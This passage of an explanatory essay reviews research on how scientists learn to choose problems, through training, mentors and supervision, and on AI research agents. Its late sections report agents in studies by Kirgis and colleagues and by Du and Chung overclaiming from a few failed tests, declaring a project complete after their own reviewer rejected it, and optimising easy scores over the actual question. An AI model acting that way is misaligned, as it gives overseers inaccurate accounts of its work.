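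*Shaping scientific careers* (Mattsson and Shibayama, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct study of whether practice at choosing problems has lasting benefits. Mattsson and Shibayama surveyed 270 mid-career life scientists about how they had divided their time during doctoral and postdoctoral training, and measured the novelty of their publications over the 15 years after the doctorate. Scientists who had spent more time in the preparatory phase of a topic, which includes identifying and formulating the research question, produced more novel work later. More time spent producing results was associated with less novel work. Both associations lasted for more than ten years after the scientists had moved on to other topics.

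Novelty rose with total time on the first topic up to a point and then fell, and scientists who had stayed too long remained less likely to make novel discoveries even after changing topic. Mattsson and Shibayama conclude that early trial and error in forming questions builds a creative skill that carries over from one topic to another. This is consistent with the differences between physicists and historians, because everyone in the survey was a life scientist, and the skill may carry over between topics in the life sciences without carrying over to history.

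It is less clear whether the early practice caused the later novelty. Inventive students may spend longer forming questions because they enjoy it. Students who needed little time to produce results may have had projects that worked, and therefore an easier start to their careers. The scientists were also recalling how they had used their time many years earlier. Novelty is only part of choosing well, since a question can be new because earlier researchers saw no reason to ask it.

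### Teaching problem choice directly

If forming questions is a skill that improves with practice, it should be teachable. The best-known attempt is the Stanford course by Fischbach and Walsh, who published its framework in *Cell* in 2024 under the title *Problem choice and decision trees in science and engineering*. The Night Science podcast episode *Michael Fischbach and the scientific decision tree* lists the main advice. Students should spend more time choosing a problem and "date" several ideas before becoming attached to one. They should decide early which parts of a project are fixed and which can change, and look for early "go/no-go" experiments, whose results determine whether the project continues.

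A decision tree for a project shows where a result could change the project's direction. Putting a go/no-go experiment near the start reduces the time a researcher can expect to lose. Suppose a project depends on an assumption that has an even chance of being false. If the researcher finds out after 18 months, as the physicist with the mirrors did, the expected loss is nine months. If a two-month test can answer the question, the expected loss is one month. The historian whose subject turned out to be exhausted could have done the equivalent by searching the literature thoroughly before applying for the grant.

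Greider's work on telomerase shows how a go/no-go test can mislead. In May 1984 she tested whether the telomere end of the DNA took up more label, as it should have if the enzyme existed. It didn't, and a student who applied the rule strictly would have stopped there. But the result could also have meant that repair enzymes had swamped the assay. A failed go/no-go experiment is a good reason to stop only if it would have worked had the idea been right, and in a new area researchers often can't be sure of that.

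The distinction between fixed and changeable parts better describes what Greider did. She kept the hypothesis and changed the assay, whereas someone who treated the assay as fixed would have had to give up the hypothesis. The same distinction could have helped the plant biologists whose searches failed, by making them decide in advance whether they were committed to a biological process or only to a particular family of genes. Fischbach also recommends using a crisis in a project to find out what the project is really about, advice that Night Science lists among the episode's highlights.

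Carl Wieman, a Nobel laureate in physics who worked on the study of the 29 decisions, has a different approach to teaching them. In *Improved Teaching of Science and Engineering Using Deliberate Practice of Problem-Solving Decisions*, Price and Wieman (2023) propose a theoretical design in which students practise particular decisions repeatedly in realistic settings and get feedback on each one. Airey, writing for teachers at Stockholm University, says it is up to individual lecturers for now to work out how their own students might practise.

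Some of these decisions are easier to give feedback on than others. An instructor can show a student that an experiment lacks a control. But if the student proposes an unimportant problem, the instructor can only say that experienced scientists wouldn't choose it, and those scientists may be wrong. A course of this kind, like other exercises that speed up feedback, teaches students to agree with experts. That will usually improve their choices, but it won't help them with problems that experts undervalue.

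Nobody appears to have tested whether either approach leads students to choose better problems. Price and colleagues described the early results from courses built on the 29 decisions as encouraging, but gave no figures and did not single out problem choice. The evidence for Fischbach's course is mainly his own experience and his students' appreciation. Mattsson and Shibayama's results support his advice to spend longer on the question, although they studied ordinary training rather than a course.

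A university with more applicants than places could run a basic test without much difficulty. It could admit students to the course by lottery, then have scientists who don't know who took it rate the problems that both groups later choose. This would show within a year or two whether the course brings students' choices closer to those of experienced scientists. Someone would have to follow the projects for much longer to find out whether the problems were actually better.

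People are already using the framework with AI. Anthropic's *Scientific Problem Selection Skills* is a set of instructions, based on Fischbach and Walsh's paper, that a language model can follow in conversation with a scientist. The scientist can pitch an idea for a new project or describe a problem in a current one, and the model helps work through it. The model plays roughly the role of the course's instructor, and the scientist still chooses the problem.

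## What mentors pass on

Scientists who choose problems well often say they learned how from the person they trained under. For *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States, many of whom had themselves worked under a laureate. They told her that the facts they learned mattered less than their masters' standards and a sense of which problems were important.

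This kind of knowledge is hard to put into words. In an interview for Web of Stories, one scientist compares research to a medieval craft, which an apprentice learns from a master and not from books. The scientist admits to not knowing "the recipe" for the craft.

Interviews with laureates can't settle whether their masters taught them taste in problems. Zuckerman's laureates were looking back on successful careers, and people who trained in the same laboratories but discovered little might remember the same lessons. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis* summarises her finding that most laureates were selective about whom they trained with, and that those who worked under a laureate generally did so before either had won the prize. Choosing a laboratory is a lot like choosing a problem, so a student who can spot an outstanding scientist before the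 Nobel committee does may already have good taste. The masters also chose their students. Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg, in *Social stratification in science*, describe Zuckerman's account as one of "bilateral associative selection" between masters and would-be apprentices. Such selection would bring the best students to the best masters even if the masters taught them nothing.

### Students of future prizewinners

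In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (PNAS, 2020), Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi tried to get around this by comparing students whose mentors looked equally good at the time. The study covers 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who wrote 1,167,518 papers between 1960 and 2017.

They grouped mentors who were alike on 11 attributes: field, gender, year of first publication, university rank, research topics, number of papers, citations, h-index (a combined measure of papers and citations), the standing of the journals they published in, number of coauthors, and number of students. They matched the mentors year by year on attributes that change over a career. One mentor in each group later won a major scientific prize, and the matching stopped in the year of that prize.

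The comparison includes the future winner's students only if they graduated before the prize, so none of them could have chosen the mentor because of it. Ma and colleagues reason that the mentor already had the ability that later won the prize, and that students could learn from it even though it didn't show in the mentor's record.

These students were 5.2 times as likely as the matched mentors' students to win a prize themselves and 4.4 times as likely to join the US National Academy of Sciences. They were also 5.4 times as likely to become what Ma and colleagues call superstars, who have a prize, academy membership and citations in the top quarter of their field. The differences shrink in a statistical model that controls for other influences on success, such as the student's university, coauthors and citations. The intervals in the table are calculated from the standard errors that Ma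 and colleagues report.

| Outcome for the student | Raw ratio | Adjusted ratio | 95% interval for the adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Joins the National Academy | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Becomes a superstar | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |

The adjusted figures are odds ratios, but the outcomes are rare enough that "2.1 times as likely" is a fair reading of the first. The result for prizes is fairly secure, but the other two are compatible with almost no difference.

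The adjusted figures may understate what mentors contribute. The model holds constant how often other scientists cite the student and whether the student has a prizewinning coauthor, and a good mentor could have helped with both.

The two groups of students took first jobs at universities of almost identical rank and went on to advise similar numbers of students. Their IQ scores, which Ma and colleagues obtained for a sample, did not differ significantly. But none of these measures would show whether some students already had a taste for unusual questions. If future prizewinners attracted such students, the matching would have missed it.

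For about ten years after graduating, the students of future prizewinners published less than the other group and averaged fewer citations a year (28 compared with 37), but then they pulled ahead. In Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), Uzzi suggests that solid, uncontroversial work is easier to publish and that other scientists take longer to see the value of more controversial ideas. This fits the view that these students had learned to pick more ambitious problems. Contacts alone would not easily explain the delay, since a well-connected mentor should help most when a student is looking for a first job. But a mentor's prize might also draw attention to former students, and some of the mentors would have won theirs by the time the students pulled ahead.

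Students also did best when they worked on topics unlike their mentor's and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. Mentors don't seem to expect this. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 62 highly productive mentors were asked about their most successful protégés and overwhelmingly named people whose careers closely resembled their own. If the main benefit of a good mentor were a promising topic, students who stayed with that topic should have done best. Uzzi believes that students instead learn how the mentor comes up with questions, and can then apply this to other topics.

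Some of this pattern could arise even if independence brings no benefit, because independence may be partly a result of success. The measure of joint work covers a protégé's entire output. Someone who leaves research soon after the doctorate may have written every paper with the mentor, while someone who publishes for thirty years will almost inevitably have gone on to work without the mentor.

### Learning from more than one mentor

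If students learn a way of choosing problems, two mentors with different approaches might teach them more than one mentor would. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 life scientists, most of them neuroscientists, who had trained under one mentor for the doctorate and another as a postdoc. It compared the wording of the abstracts that each trainee and mentor had published before the training ended, excluding papers they had written together. Trainees were more likely to stay in academia if their two mentors' work differed and their own work resembled both. The physicists who built a research programme by combining techniques from two laboratories did something similar.

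"Staying in academia" here means going on to train at least one student or postdoc, which 60% of the trainees never did. It therefore measures whether trainees got a job that comes with students, which a person can do without choosing problems well. Liénard and colleagues point out that a trainee with two dissimilar mentors can draw on a larger combined network when looking for work. In their full model, the number of people the mentors had trained improved the predictions far more than any measure of similarity. For each additional person the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade, the trainee's odds of staying in academia rose by about 9%.

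They tested two forms of selection and found that neither a move to a more prolific mentor after the doctorate nor a move into a subfield where more people were getting jobs explained the results. It is still possible that combining two lines of work is difficult and that the people who manage it would have done well anyway.

Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, found that diverse supervision also has a drawback. They used records of 95,502 scientists, mainly mathematicians, who finished their doctorates between 1945 and 2000. For the 9,296 who had two supervisors, they measured how far apart the supervisors were in the academic family tree. Pairs scored 0 if one had supervised the other and 1 if they shared no known academic ancestor.

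Going from closely related supervisors (0 on this scale) to unrelated ones (1) multiplied the expected number of doctoral students that a scientist later supervised by 1.07, among those in a position to supervise. But it also multiplied the odds of never supervising anyone by 1.14. Wuestman and colleagues therefore call diverse supervision a high-risk, high-gain strategy. If half of the students with closely related supervisors would never be in a position to supervise, that share would rise to about 53% with unrelated supervisors. The rest would supervise more doctoral students on average, but only enough to offset this loss, so the average across the whole group would hardly change.

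The effects are small, and the measure is crude because two mathematicians with no common academic ancestor may still think about problems in the same way. Liénard and colleagues found that the difference between the mentors' published work improved their predictions, while distance in the academic family tree added nothing useful. The difference in measures may explain why they found a benefit and Wuestman and colleagues described a gamble, although the studies also covered different fields and stages of training.

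### Losing the professors

A better way to remove selection is to find students who lost good teachers for reasons unrelated to the students. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) studies such a case in Nazi Germany. In April 1933 the new government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934 it had dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors, who had produced nearly half of German mathematicians' output, weighted by later citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 professors and the University of Berlin lost five of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

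Waldinger collected data on all 690 students who received a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He compared how students' results changed in departments that lost professors with how they changed elsewhere over the same years. This comparison accounts for the fact that Göttingen's students had always been unusually good and that Nazi policy affected students everywhere.

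Faculty quality, which Waldinger measured by the average citations to the work of a department's professors, made a large difference. A one-standard-deviation increase in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, and lifetime citations by 6.3. Overall, 24% of students published in a top journal, 19% became full professors, and the average number of lifetime citations was about 11.

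Students could still move, however. About 30% changed university at least twice, and outstanding students had often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin for the doctorate. If talented students avoided the weakened departments after 1933, some of the estimated effect would reflect their choice of department rather than the teaching they received. Even so, Waldinger's study provides better evidence than the matching studies that students benefit from good teachers, because the government did not choose which professors to dismiss by how promising their students were.

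Waldinger measured the average quality of a department, which includes lecturers and colleagues as well as the supervisor, so his results are weaker evidence about a single mentor. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that the dismissals did the most harm to the later careers of students whose supervisors were highly cited, so the supervisor probably mattered a good deal.

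### Judgment, contacts or reputation

Even if selection explained none of these results, students might have gained contacts rather than judgment. The professors who left Göttingen could no longer suggest good problems to students there or recommend them for jobs at other universities. Waldinger says that a better university gives students both superior skills and contacts.

Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, reports that the quality of local colleagues made a large difference to doctoral students but none to professors' own productivity. He points out that young researchers do not yet belong to a professional network outside their university, which suggests that students benefit at least partly from contacts. But professors also have less to learn, so we would expect the same difference if students were acquiring judgment.

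A famous mentor can also affect how other scientists see a student's work. Merton (1968), in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, used Zuckerman's interviews to argue that eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. A student who publishes with a famous scientist may get hardly any credit at first. If the student later does good work alone, readers revise their opinion of the earlier papers, and one laureate thought the student often ends up better off for the association. Merton's account would also predict the slow start and later success that Ma and colleagues found.

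Prizes are especially open to this kind of influence because candidates need someone to nominate them. In economics, previous laureates can make nominations. LSE's *Nobel dynasties* (2024) compares winners with people who could have won, and concludes that the best strategy for winning is to have a laureate among one's students. In many cases the student won before the professor. Professors don't usually learn judgment from their own students, so nominations, reputation or a fashionable field must account for most of this advantage. The same influences could presumably help a laureate's students too.

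Ma and colleagues' figures contain a similar hint. A mentor's membership of the National Academy multiplied a student's odds of election by about 2.1, while a mentor's future prize multiplied them by only 1.4. For the student's chance of winning a prize, the mentor's future prize mattered more than academy membership. Existing members elect new ones, so this is roughly what would happen if contacts did more for election and ability did more for prizes, although academy members are also very good scientists who may be very good teachers.

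Given these results, good mentors probably improve their students' careers, and contacts are unlikely to be the whole reason, given the slow start and equal first jobs in Ma and colleagues' study. But the results don't show that students learned to choose better problems. Testing this would require looking at the choices themselves. For example, students could rank research proposals at the start and end of their training, using projects that already have results the students haven't seen. If mentors pass on judgment, students of the best mentors should improve the most.

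### Learning from recorded decisions

An AI agent can't benefit from a mentor's contacts, so a mentor's example can help it only by changing what it does. Its closest equivalent to a mentor is a stronger model. In distillation, developers train a model to reproduce what a stronger one writes, so the weaker model can pick up habits, good or bad, that were never stated as rules. A model that learned to choose problems this way would inherit the stronger model's mistakes about which problems matter, and the most capable model would have no stronger model to learn from.

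Agents could learn from human researchers, but papers are a poor record of how those researchers worked. A paper describes the method that succeeded and rarely mentions those tried before it. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for the missing steps in Git, a program that researchers use to save versions of their code. Each saved change, or commit, has a date, so a project's history shows what the researchers tried and in what order.

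The study started with about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and kept those with a public code history covering at least 30 days before the paper appeared. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the code changes in order, ignored routine maintenance, and grouped the rest into research decisions, such as replacing part of a method or adding a test on new data. Each decision needed an exact quotation from the code as evidence. This produced 13,271 decisions from 599 projects. The project teams later dropped or replaced nearly a quarter of them.

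Gong and colleagues then gave a model the first one, two or three decisions of a project it had not seen and asked it to predict the next. Another model compared the prediction with what the researchers had done and awarded up to two points for the right part of the project and up to two for the right kind of action. A model could therefore get full marks for suggesting a different dataset from the one the researchers added.

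Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a relatively small model, made the predictions. In some versions of the test it also received example projects, or advice that a stronger model, Opus 5, wrote after studying 19 projects. The table averages the results over the three lengths of history.

| What the model received besides the project's history | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.33 |
| Two example projects chosen at random | 1.24 |
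| The two most relevant example projects | 1.44 |
| Advice based on final papers | 1.33 |
| Advice based on decisions in shuffled order | 1.35 |
| Advice based on decisions in their real order | 1.62 |

The best advice raised the score by a modest 0.29, or about one extra point in every three or four predictions. Opus 5 wrote both this advice and the advice based on final papers, which made almost no difference, so the improvement seems to have come from the researchers' recorded decisions rather than the stronger model's own judgment. The order of the decisions also mattered, presumably because a decision makes more sense as a response to the one before it.

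Written advice also worked better than examples, so some of the craft of research can apparently be put into words. One recurring pattern in the records is to build a small, simple version of a problem when several mechanisms could explain a result. Another is to try a different way of measuring before concluding that the thing being measured isn't there, as Greider did when she changed her assay for telomerase. When Gong and colleagues gave such patterns to GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations with a researcher, it became more likely to suggest identifying the faulty component before trying a remedy.

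They also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, directly on the decisions. It was first trained to imitate the recorded sequences, then trained by reinforcement learning, which scored each prediction by how closely it resembled the researchers' decision. The reinforcement learning raised its average score from 1.20 to 1.51.

All these scores measure how closely a model matches what people did, not whether it is right. A model would lose points for suggesting a better experiment than the one the researchers ran, and would get full credit for predicting a decision they later abandoned. The most successful protégés in Ma and colleagues' study moved away from their mentors' topics, but rewarding resemblance gives a model no incentive to depart from what people did.

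The larger gap is that the records begin after the researchers have chosen their problem. Every decision in them concerns how to carry out a project, so a model can learn when to change a method but not which questions are worth pursuing. It also can't learn when to give up on a project, because every project in the collection ended in a paper at a leading conference. Someone working in a laboratory also sees the ideas that the group discusses for an afternoon and never tries, and the projects that it drops after a year.

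A code history also omits most of the reasons for researchers' decisions. Gong and colleagues told the model that extracted the decisions never to invent a motive, which keeps made-up reasons out of the data but leaves the researchers' changes of course unexplained. A comparable record of Greider's work would include the change of assay but not the conversations with Blackburn that led to it, and another student would have needed to hear those conversations.

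A model learns from choices that researchers made in their own projects, but it can't ask them what they would do in its place. A doctoral student can bring a plan to someone more experienced, who may see that it won't work and say so before the student has spent six months on it.

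## How supervisors keep students out of dead ends

Supervisors usually steer students away from dead ends before any experiment has failed. They choose or approve a student's first problem, decide how long the student may look around before starting, and ask about progress every week or so. They only occasionally have to tell a student to drop a project or stick with it. Throughout, they can draw on projects the student never saw, including some that failed.

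### A first problem that should work

Alon recommends an easy first problem. Other people in the laboratory have usually done similar experiments, so a beginner who gets no result can, as in a practical class, look for a mistake in technique before doubting the idea.

Zhu and Zhou (2026) interviewed 18 graduate students, five supervisors and six administrators in China for *Support ecology in master’s research development*. One first-year student's supervisor had divided the start of the degree into taking foundation courses, reading about classic models, reproducing a baseline and comparing possible topics. Reproducing a baseline means getting an existing method to give its known result, which is one of the safest tasks in research because someone has already done it. Another student, who had little guidance from a supervisor and relied on senior students, knew that the work took effort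 but "did not know whether the path of my effort was correct".

A supervisor can also make a hard problem easier. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, which draws on interviews and observation in American cancer laboratories up to 1986, Fujimura (1988) repeats her 1987 argument that scientists have to make their problems "doable". They do this through what sociologists call articulation work, bringing together money, laboratory space, staff, skills, materials and an audience for the results. A new student has almost none of these. The same question can therefore be a dead end for a student working alone and a sensible project in a laboratory that already has the grant, the equipment and a postdoc who knows the technique.

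In cancer research, standard methods for recombining and copying DNA helped everyone avoid dead ends. Until the mid-1970s, nobody had the technology to test theories of cancer at the molecular level. Ten years later, a laboratory could find workable problems almost at once by combining these methods with oncogene theory, which traces cancer to normal genes that turn into cancer genes. The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and 648 in 1987. By 1984, Fujimura says, scientists were taking up oncogene research mainly because so many others had.

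A supervisor who looked only for doable problems would have sent students into the same crowd. Funders also encouraged the choice of doable problems. A tumour virologist told Fujimura that funders would not support anyone who warned them not to expect progress within five years. So a safe problem may help the laboratory's funding at least as much as it helps the student.

### Three months before committing

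Alon does not let new students and postdocs in his laboratory commit to a problem in their first three months. They read, discuss and plan, and the laboratory then celebrates the start of the research. Alon thinks people too often take the first problem that comes to mind. He expects newcomers to feel the urge to start producing something, and the rule is meant to keep them from acting on it.

Suppose a bad choice wastes two years, about what Carter lost on her yeast model. Three months of planning would save as much time as it takes, on average, if it lowered the chance of such a choice by 12.5 percentage points, for example from 40% to 27.5%. Alon is more optimistic and says every week spent choosing can save months or years later. He has no data on this, but the calculation suggests that planning needn't work very well to be worthwhile.

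Alon acknowledges that some scientists aren't free to choose their problems, and that taking time to choose is especially hard when money is short or a grant deadline is close. The historian who wrote an application in six weeks and then found the subject exhausted was in roughly this position. Taking time also does little good unless the student knows what to look for, such as the early go/no-go experiments in Fischbach's decision trees.

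### Questions at the laboratory meeting

Once a project is under way, supervisors mostly follow it through regular meetings. One supervisor in Zhu and Zhou's study has every student report what they did that week, what problems they met and what they plan to do next. Another expects students in materials science to explain their failed experiments as well as their successful ones. A student recalled being told to fear not knowing the reason for a failure, rather than the failure itself.

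Zhu and Zhou also surveyed 378 master's students. Those who were more satisfied with their supervisor reported somewhat better research progress, but the association was about twice as strong for satisfaction with the administrators who explained procedures and sent reminders. The students rated their own progress, and the ratings included work–life balance, so the survey is weak evidence about whether they had good problems. It does suggest that routine administrative help is part of what keeps students on course.

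The best evidence on what happens in meetings comes from the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. In *How scientists think*, he describes spending the first four months getting to know the scientists and finding out where new ideas came from. One of the main sources was the weekly meeting, where one member presented recent work and the others asked questions. Dunbar recorded these meetings and interviewed the presenters before and after. The recordings were important because scientists often couldn't remember how an idea had developed.

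At four meetings in one laboratory, the presenters described results from 70 experimental conditions. They had expected 22 of the results, were surprised by 18, and had made no prediction about the other 30. The group had 23 exchanges about the expected results, roughly one each, and 176 about the surprises, roughly ten each. Ten of the surprises contradicted the presenter's hypothesis, and eight of those led someone to propose a new one.

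Colleagues also changed what presenters concluded. In an HIV laboratory, a postdoc drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings, and the others narrowed, extended, replaced or threw out seven of them. These changes weren't necessarily improvements, but psychologists have found that people working alone have great difficulty thinking of other explanations for their data. A student who can think of only one explanation for a failed experiment will probably either repeat the experiment or give up.

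The meetings also let people learn from the laboratory's earlier experiments. Dunbar counted 99 analogies across 16 meetings. Ten were attempts to fix an experiment, often by borrowing a step from a similar one that had worked. Of the 31 analogies to a specific earlier case in the same organism, 22 used a case from the scientists' own laboratory. Many such experiments are presumably never published, so a student elsewhere could not have looked them up.

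Early in a project, scientists tended to pay little attention to an unexpected result if it contradicted only an assumption they had made to get the experiment working. Later they took notice of any surprise. A student could therefore spend months building on a faulty assay whose first results had already looked odd, so the early stage of a project is a good time for a supervisor to ask questions.

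Dunbar later told Times Higher Education that more than half of the experiments in his recordings gave unexpected results, and that laboratories have developed "fairly sophisticated structures" for dealing with them. He describes the outcomes of ten projects in three of the laboratories. Six led to discoveries or breakthroughs, but the other four failed, stalled or fell short of their goal despite these structures. All four laboratories were highly successful, and he had no comparison group that worked without such meetings.

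### Telling a student to stop

A supervisor who expects research to go straight from question to answer will tend to blame the student for delays. Alon wants supervisors to support students through "the cloud", the period when nothing works, and to notice when a better problem has appeared. These aims can conflict, because a student who most needs encouragement may be working on a project that will never succeed.

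The supervisor's main advantage is having seen more projects. The head of the largest laboratory Dunbar studied had 22 postdocs and five graduate students, and could watch more projects succeed or stall in a few years than most students will ever run.

But supervisors learn less from their decisions to stop projects than from their decisions to continue them. If a supervisor tells a student to continue and the project fails, both of them find out, but if the supervisor tells the student to stop, they may never learn whether another six months would have been enough. If Blackburn had told Greider to give up in November 1984, they might reasonably have concluded that telomerase did not exist. A supervisor could stop projects too readily for an entire career and discover the mistake only if another laboratory succeeded with the same idea.

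### When the advice is bad

Supervisors also send students into dead ends. Gunnarsson, Jonasson and Billhult (2013), in *The experience of disagreement between students and supervisors in PhD education*, interviewed nine supervisors and seven doctoral students in Sweden and England. One student described a professor who would think of an idea on the spot and say "try that, why not". As a beginner, the student took every suggestion seriously and pursued it until there was nothing left to try. Only with time did the student learn that some of these ideas could safely be ignored.

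Supervisors know many projects, but they know each one less well than the student working on it. One supervisor estimated that a student thinks about nothing else, while the supervisor gives the project an hour every three or four weeks. A student complained that supervisors forgot earlier work and raised objections the student had already dealt with. When a student proposed a method that one supervisor didn't understand, the supervisor worried about not being able to tell whether it was flawed. Another said they often ask a third person in such cases.

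Gunnarsson and colleagues suggest that students who disagree with their supervisors early in a doctorate may be immature, while those who disagree later may be learning to make decisions. This was the researchers' own impression, not something the interviewees said, but it fits the way students' knowledge of their projects grows. Advice to abandon a project probably deserves more weight in the first year than in the fourth, when the student is likely to know the project much better than the supervisor.

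Supervisors can also pull students towards their own specialty. One of the doctoral students felt at first that the supervisors' interests were deciding what went into the thesis, but the student got their own way in the end. In *Challenges to research progression among part-time master's students in nursing in China*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 students from one medical university, two of whom had already withdrawn. One student had spent a year of a degree meant to take three trying to get a topic approved, because the supervisor insisted on her own specialty and the student neither understood it nor felt able to pursue it.

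Some of this pull is reasonable, since supervisors give their most reliable advice in their own specialty and usually have the equipment for it. Both studies were small. The nursing study recruited only students who had fallen behind, and participants in the other were asked specifically about disagreements, so the studies show how supervision goes wrong but not how often.

### Agents that supervise themselves

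An AI agent working alone has to decide how long to explore, what a failure means and when to stop. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

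One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for calls to the model and a separate computing budget. They did nearly all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

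The human authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. The agents rejected these hypotheses after small tests on artificial data or hand-picked examples. They started with their most ambitious idea and moved to a less ambitious one after each failure, so they tended to finish with the least interesting. David Africa, one of the authors, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

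In the project on tables, the agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, and spent most of the remaining time writing this up as a paper. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful tests.

In trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit too early, so they introduced a rule similar to Alon's three-month rule, except that it allowed early release. An agent could not start writing its paper for 48 hours unless a subagent, a helper that the main agent can call on, judged that it had explored enough. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

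Criticism did not help much either. The agents could send drafts to a reviewer subagent that saw only the finished paper, and over about fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The AI reviews contained many of the objections the human experts later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave both similar weight. A supervisor could have helped by pointing out which objection was fatal. It is less clear whether the AI reviewer could have done this, because it reviewed only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too.

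Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could check their spending at any moment and often did. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly.

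These results cover only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had got nowhere, which may have encouraged the negative result on tables. Stronger models have since come out. Two of the researchers summarized the study in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They note that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study, and that their coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into an early view. Someone could help locked-in agents by making them reconsider, but if the agents lacked creativity, more time and encouragement would probably have produced a longer paper with the same faults.

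### Station's Supervisor

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* describes an attempt to give agents a supervisor. In it, Wenyu Du and Stephen Chung extend Station, a simulated research community in which six agents choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. Every agent acts once per tick, the simulation's unit of time. A run lasts 300 ticks, and an ordinary agent can stay for up to 150.

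New agents work alone for their first 20 ticks. After that, they must send an agent called the Supervisor a research proposal and commit to it for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor is a GPT model that published a paper earlier in the run and then gave up its own experiments. It meets the other agents every 10 or 20 ticks to ask what they have done and what they plan to do, much as the Chinese supervisors do each week.

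Du and Chung forbid the Supervisor to suggest research directions or technical fixes. It approves almost any complete proposal relevant to the task, then rejects almost every request to change direction before the 60 ticks are up. An agent with negative results has to investigate further or try another version of the same idea. The Supervisor makes an exception only if the work is impossible, for example because an essential software package is missing.

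The other addition, Meta Reflection, makes each agent stop every 50 ticks and review its own work as an outside human expert would. GPT-5.5 writes these reviews whichever model the agent normally uses, because Du and Chung had found GPT agents more rigorous. The system picks a prompt at random. One covers whether the agent has been abandoning directions after a few failures or endlessly refining a hopeless method, and others cover overclaiming or long-term plans.

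In one case, an agent was analysing how a game-playing AI tracks fixed walls. The agent learned from the review that this had little to do with the main question, how the AI plans. The agent then applied the same analysis to the boxes the AI has to push, which did bear on planning. A good supervisor might make this kind of correction, since it kept the useful method and changed what the agent used it for.

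Du and Chung tested Station on three papers that human researchers had presented as talks at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They gave the agents each paper's main question, withheld its findings and turned off web access. They had divided the findings into 10 to 12 parts, and GPT-5.5 counted how many appeared in the agents' final report with supporting evidence. An author of one of the papers checked 66 of these judgments and agreed with 64. Du and Chung also gave the same questions and a similar amount of time for experiments to Codex Multiagent-v2 and AI Scientist-v2, two systems that coordinate their work centrally.

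| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a game-playing AI plans | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Hidden structure in language models' outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How a type of neural network stores and forgets information | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

To find out how much the Supervisor and Meta Reflection contributed, Du and Chung removed both and repeated the planning task. The share of findings recovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, or by about two of the paper's 11 findings. Because they removed the two together, the comparison can't show which one helped. They also ran it on only one task, with three runs of each version.

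Even without the additions, Station recovered about three times as many findings on this task as the best competing system. Around two thirds of its lead therefore came from something else, perhaps from having several agents that follow different ideas and read one another's papers. The agents stayed with a direction for an average of 55.5 ticks without the additions and 67 with them, so they abandoned projects much less readily than the strict 60-tick rule might suggest.

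Some of the proposals the Supervisor protected may have been weak. One of the planning paper's authors rated the 24 research proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5. This author thought they focused too much on details that would reveal little about the main question. This is one person's opinion, and researchers may undervalue approaches that differ from their own. But a human supervisor who thought so little of a proposal would probably have said so at the first meeting, whereas Station's Supervisor has instructions to approve it and hold the agent to it.

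The agents did worst on the question about how networks store and forget information. They put much of their effort into making the networks remember more, which gave them a clear score to improve, while the human researchers had tried to explain how the memory works. Du and Chung call this an example of the streetlight effect, the habit of working on what is easy to measure rather than on what matters to the question. Persistence doesn't prevent this, because an agent can commit itself for 60 ticks to improving a score as easily as to explaining a mechanism.

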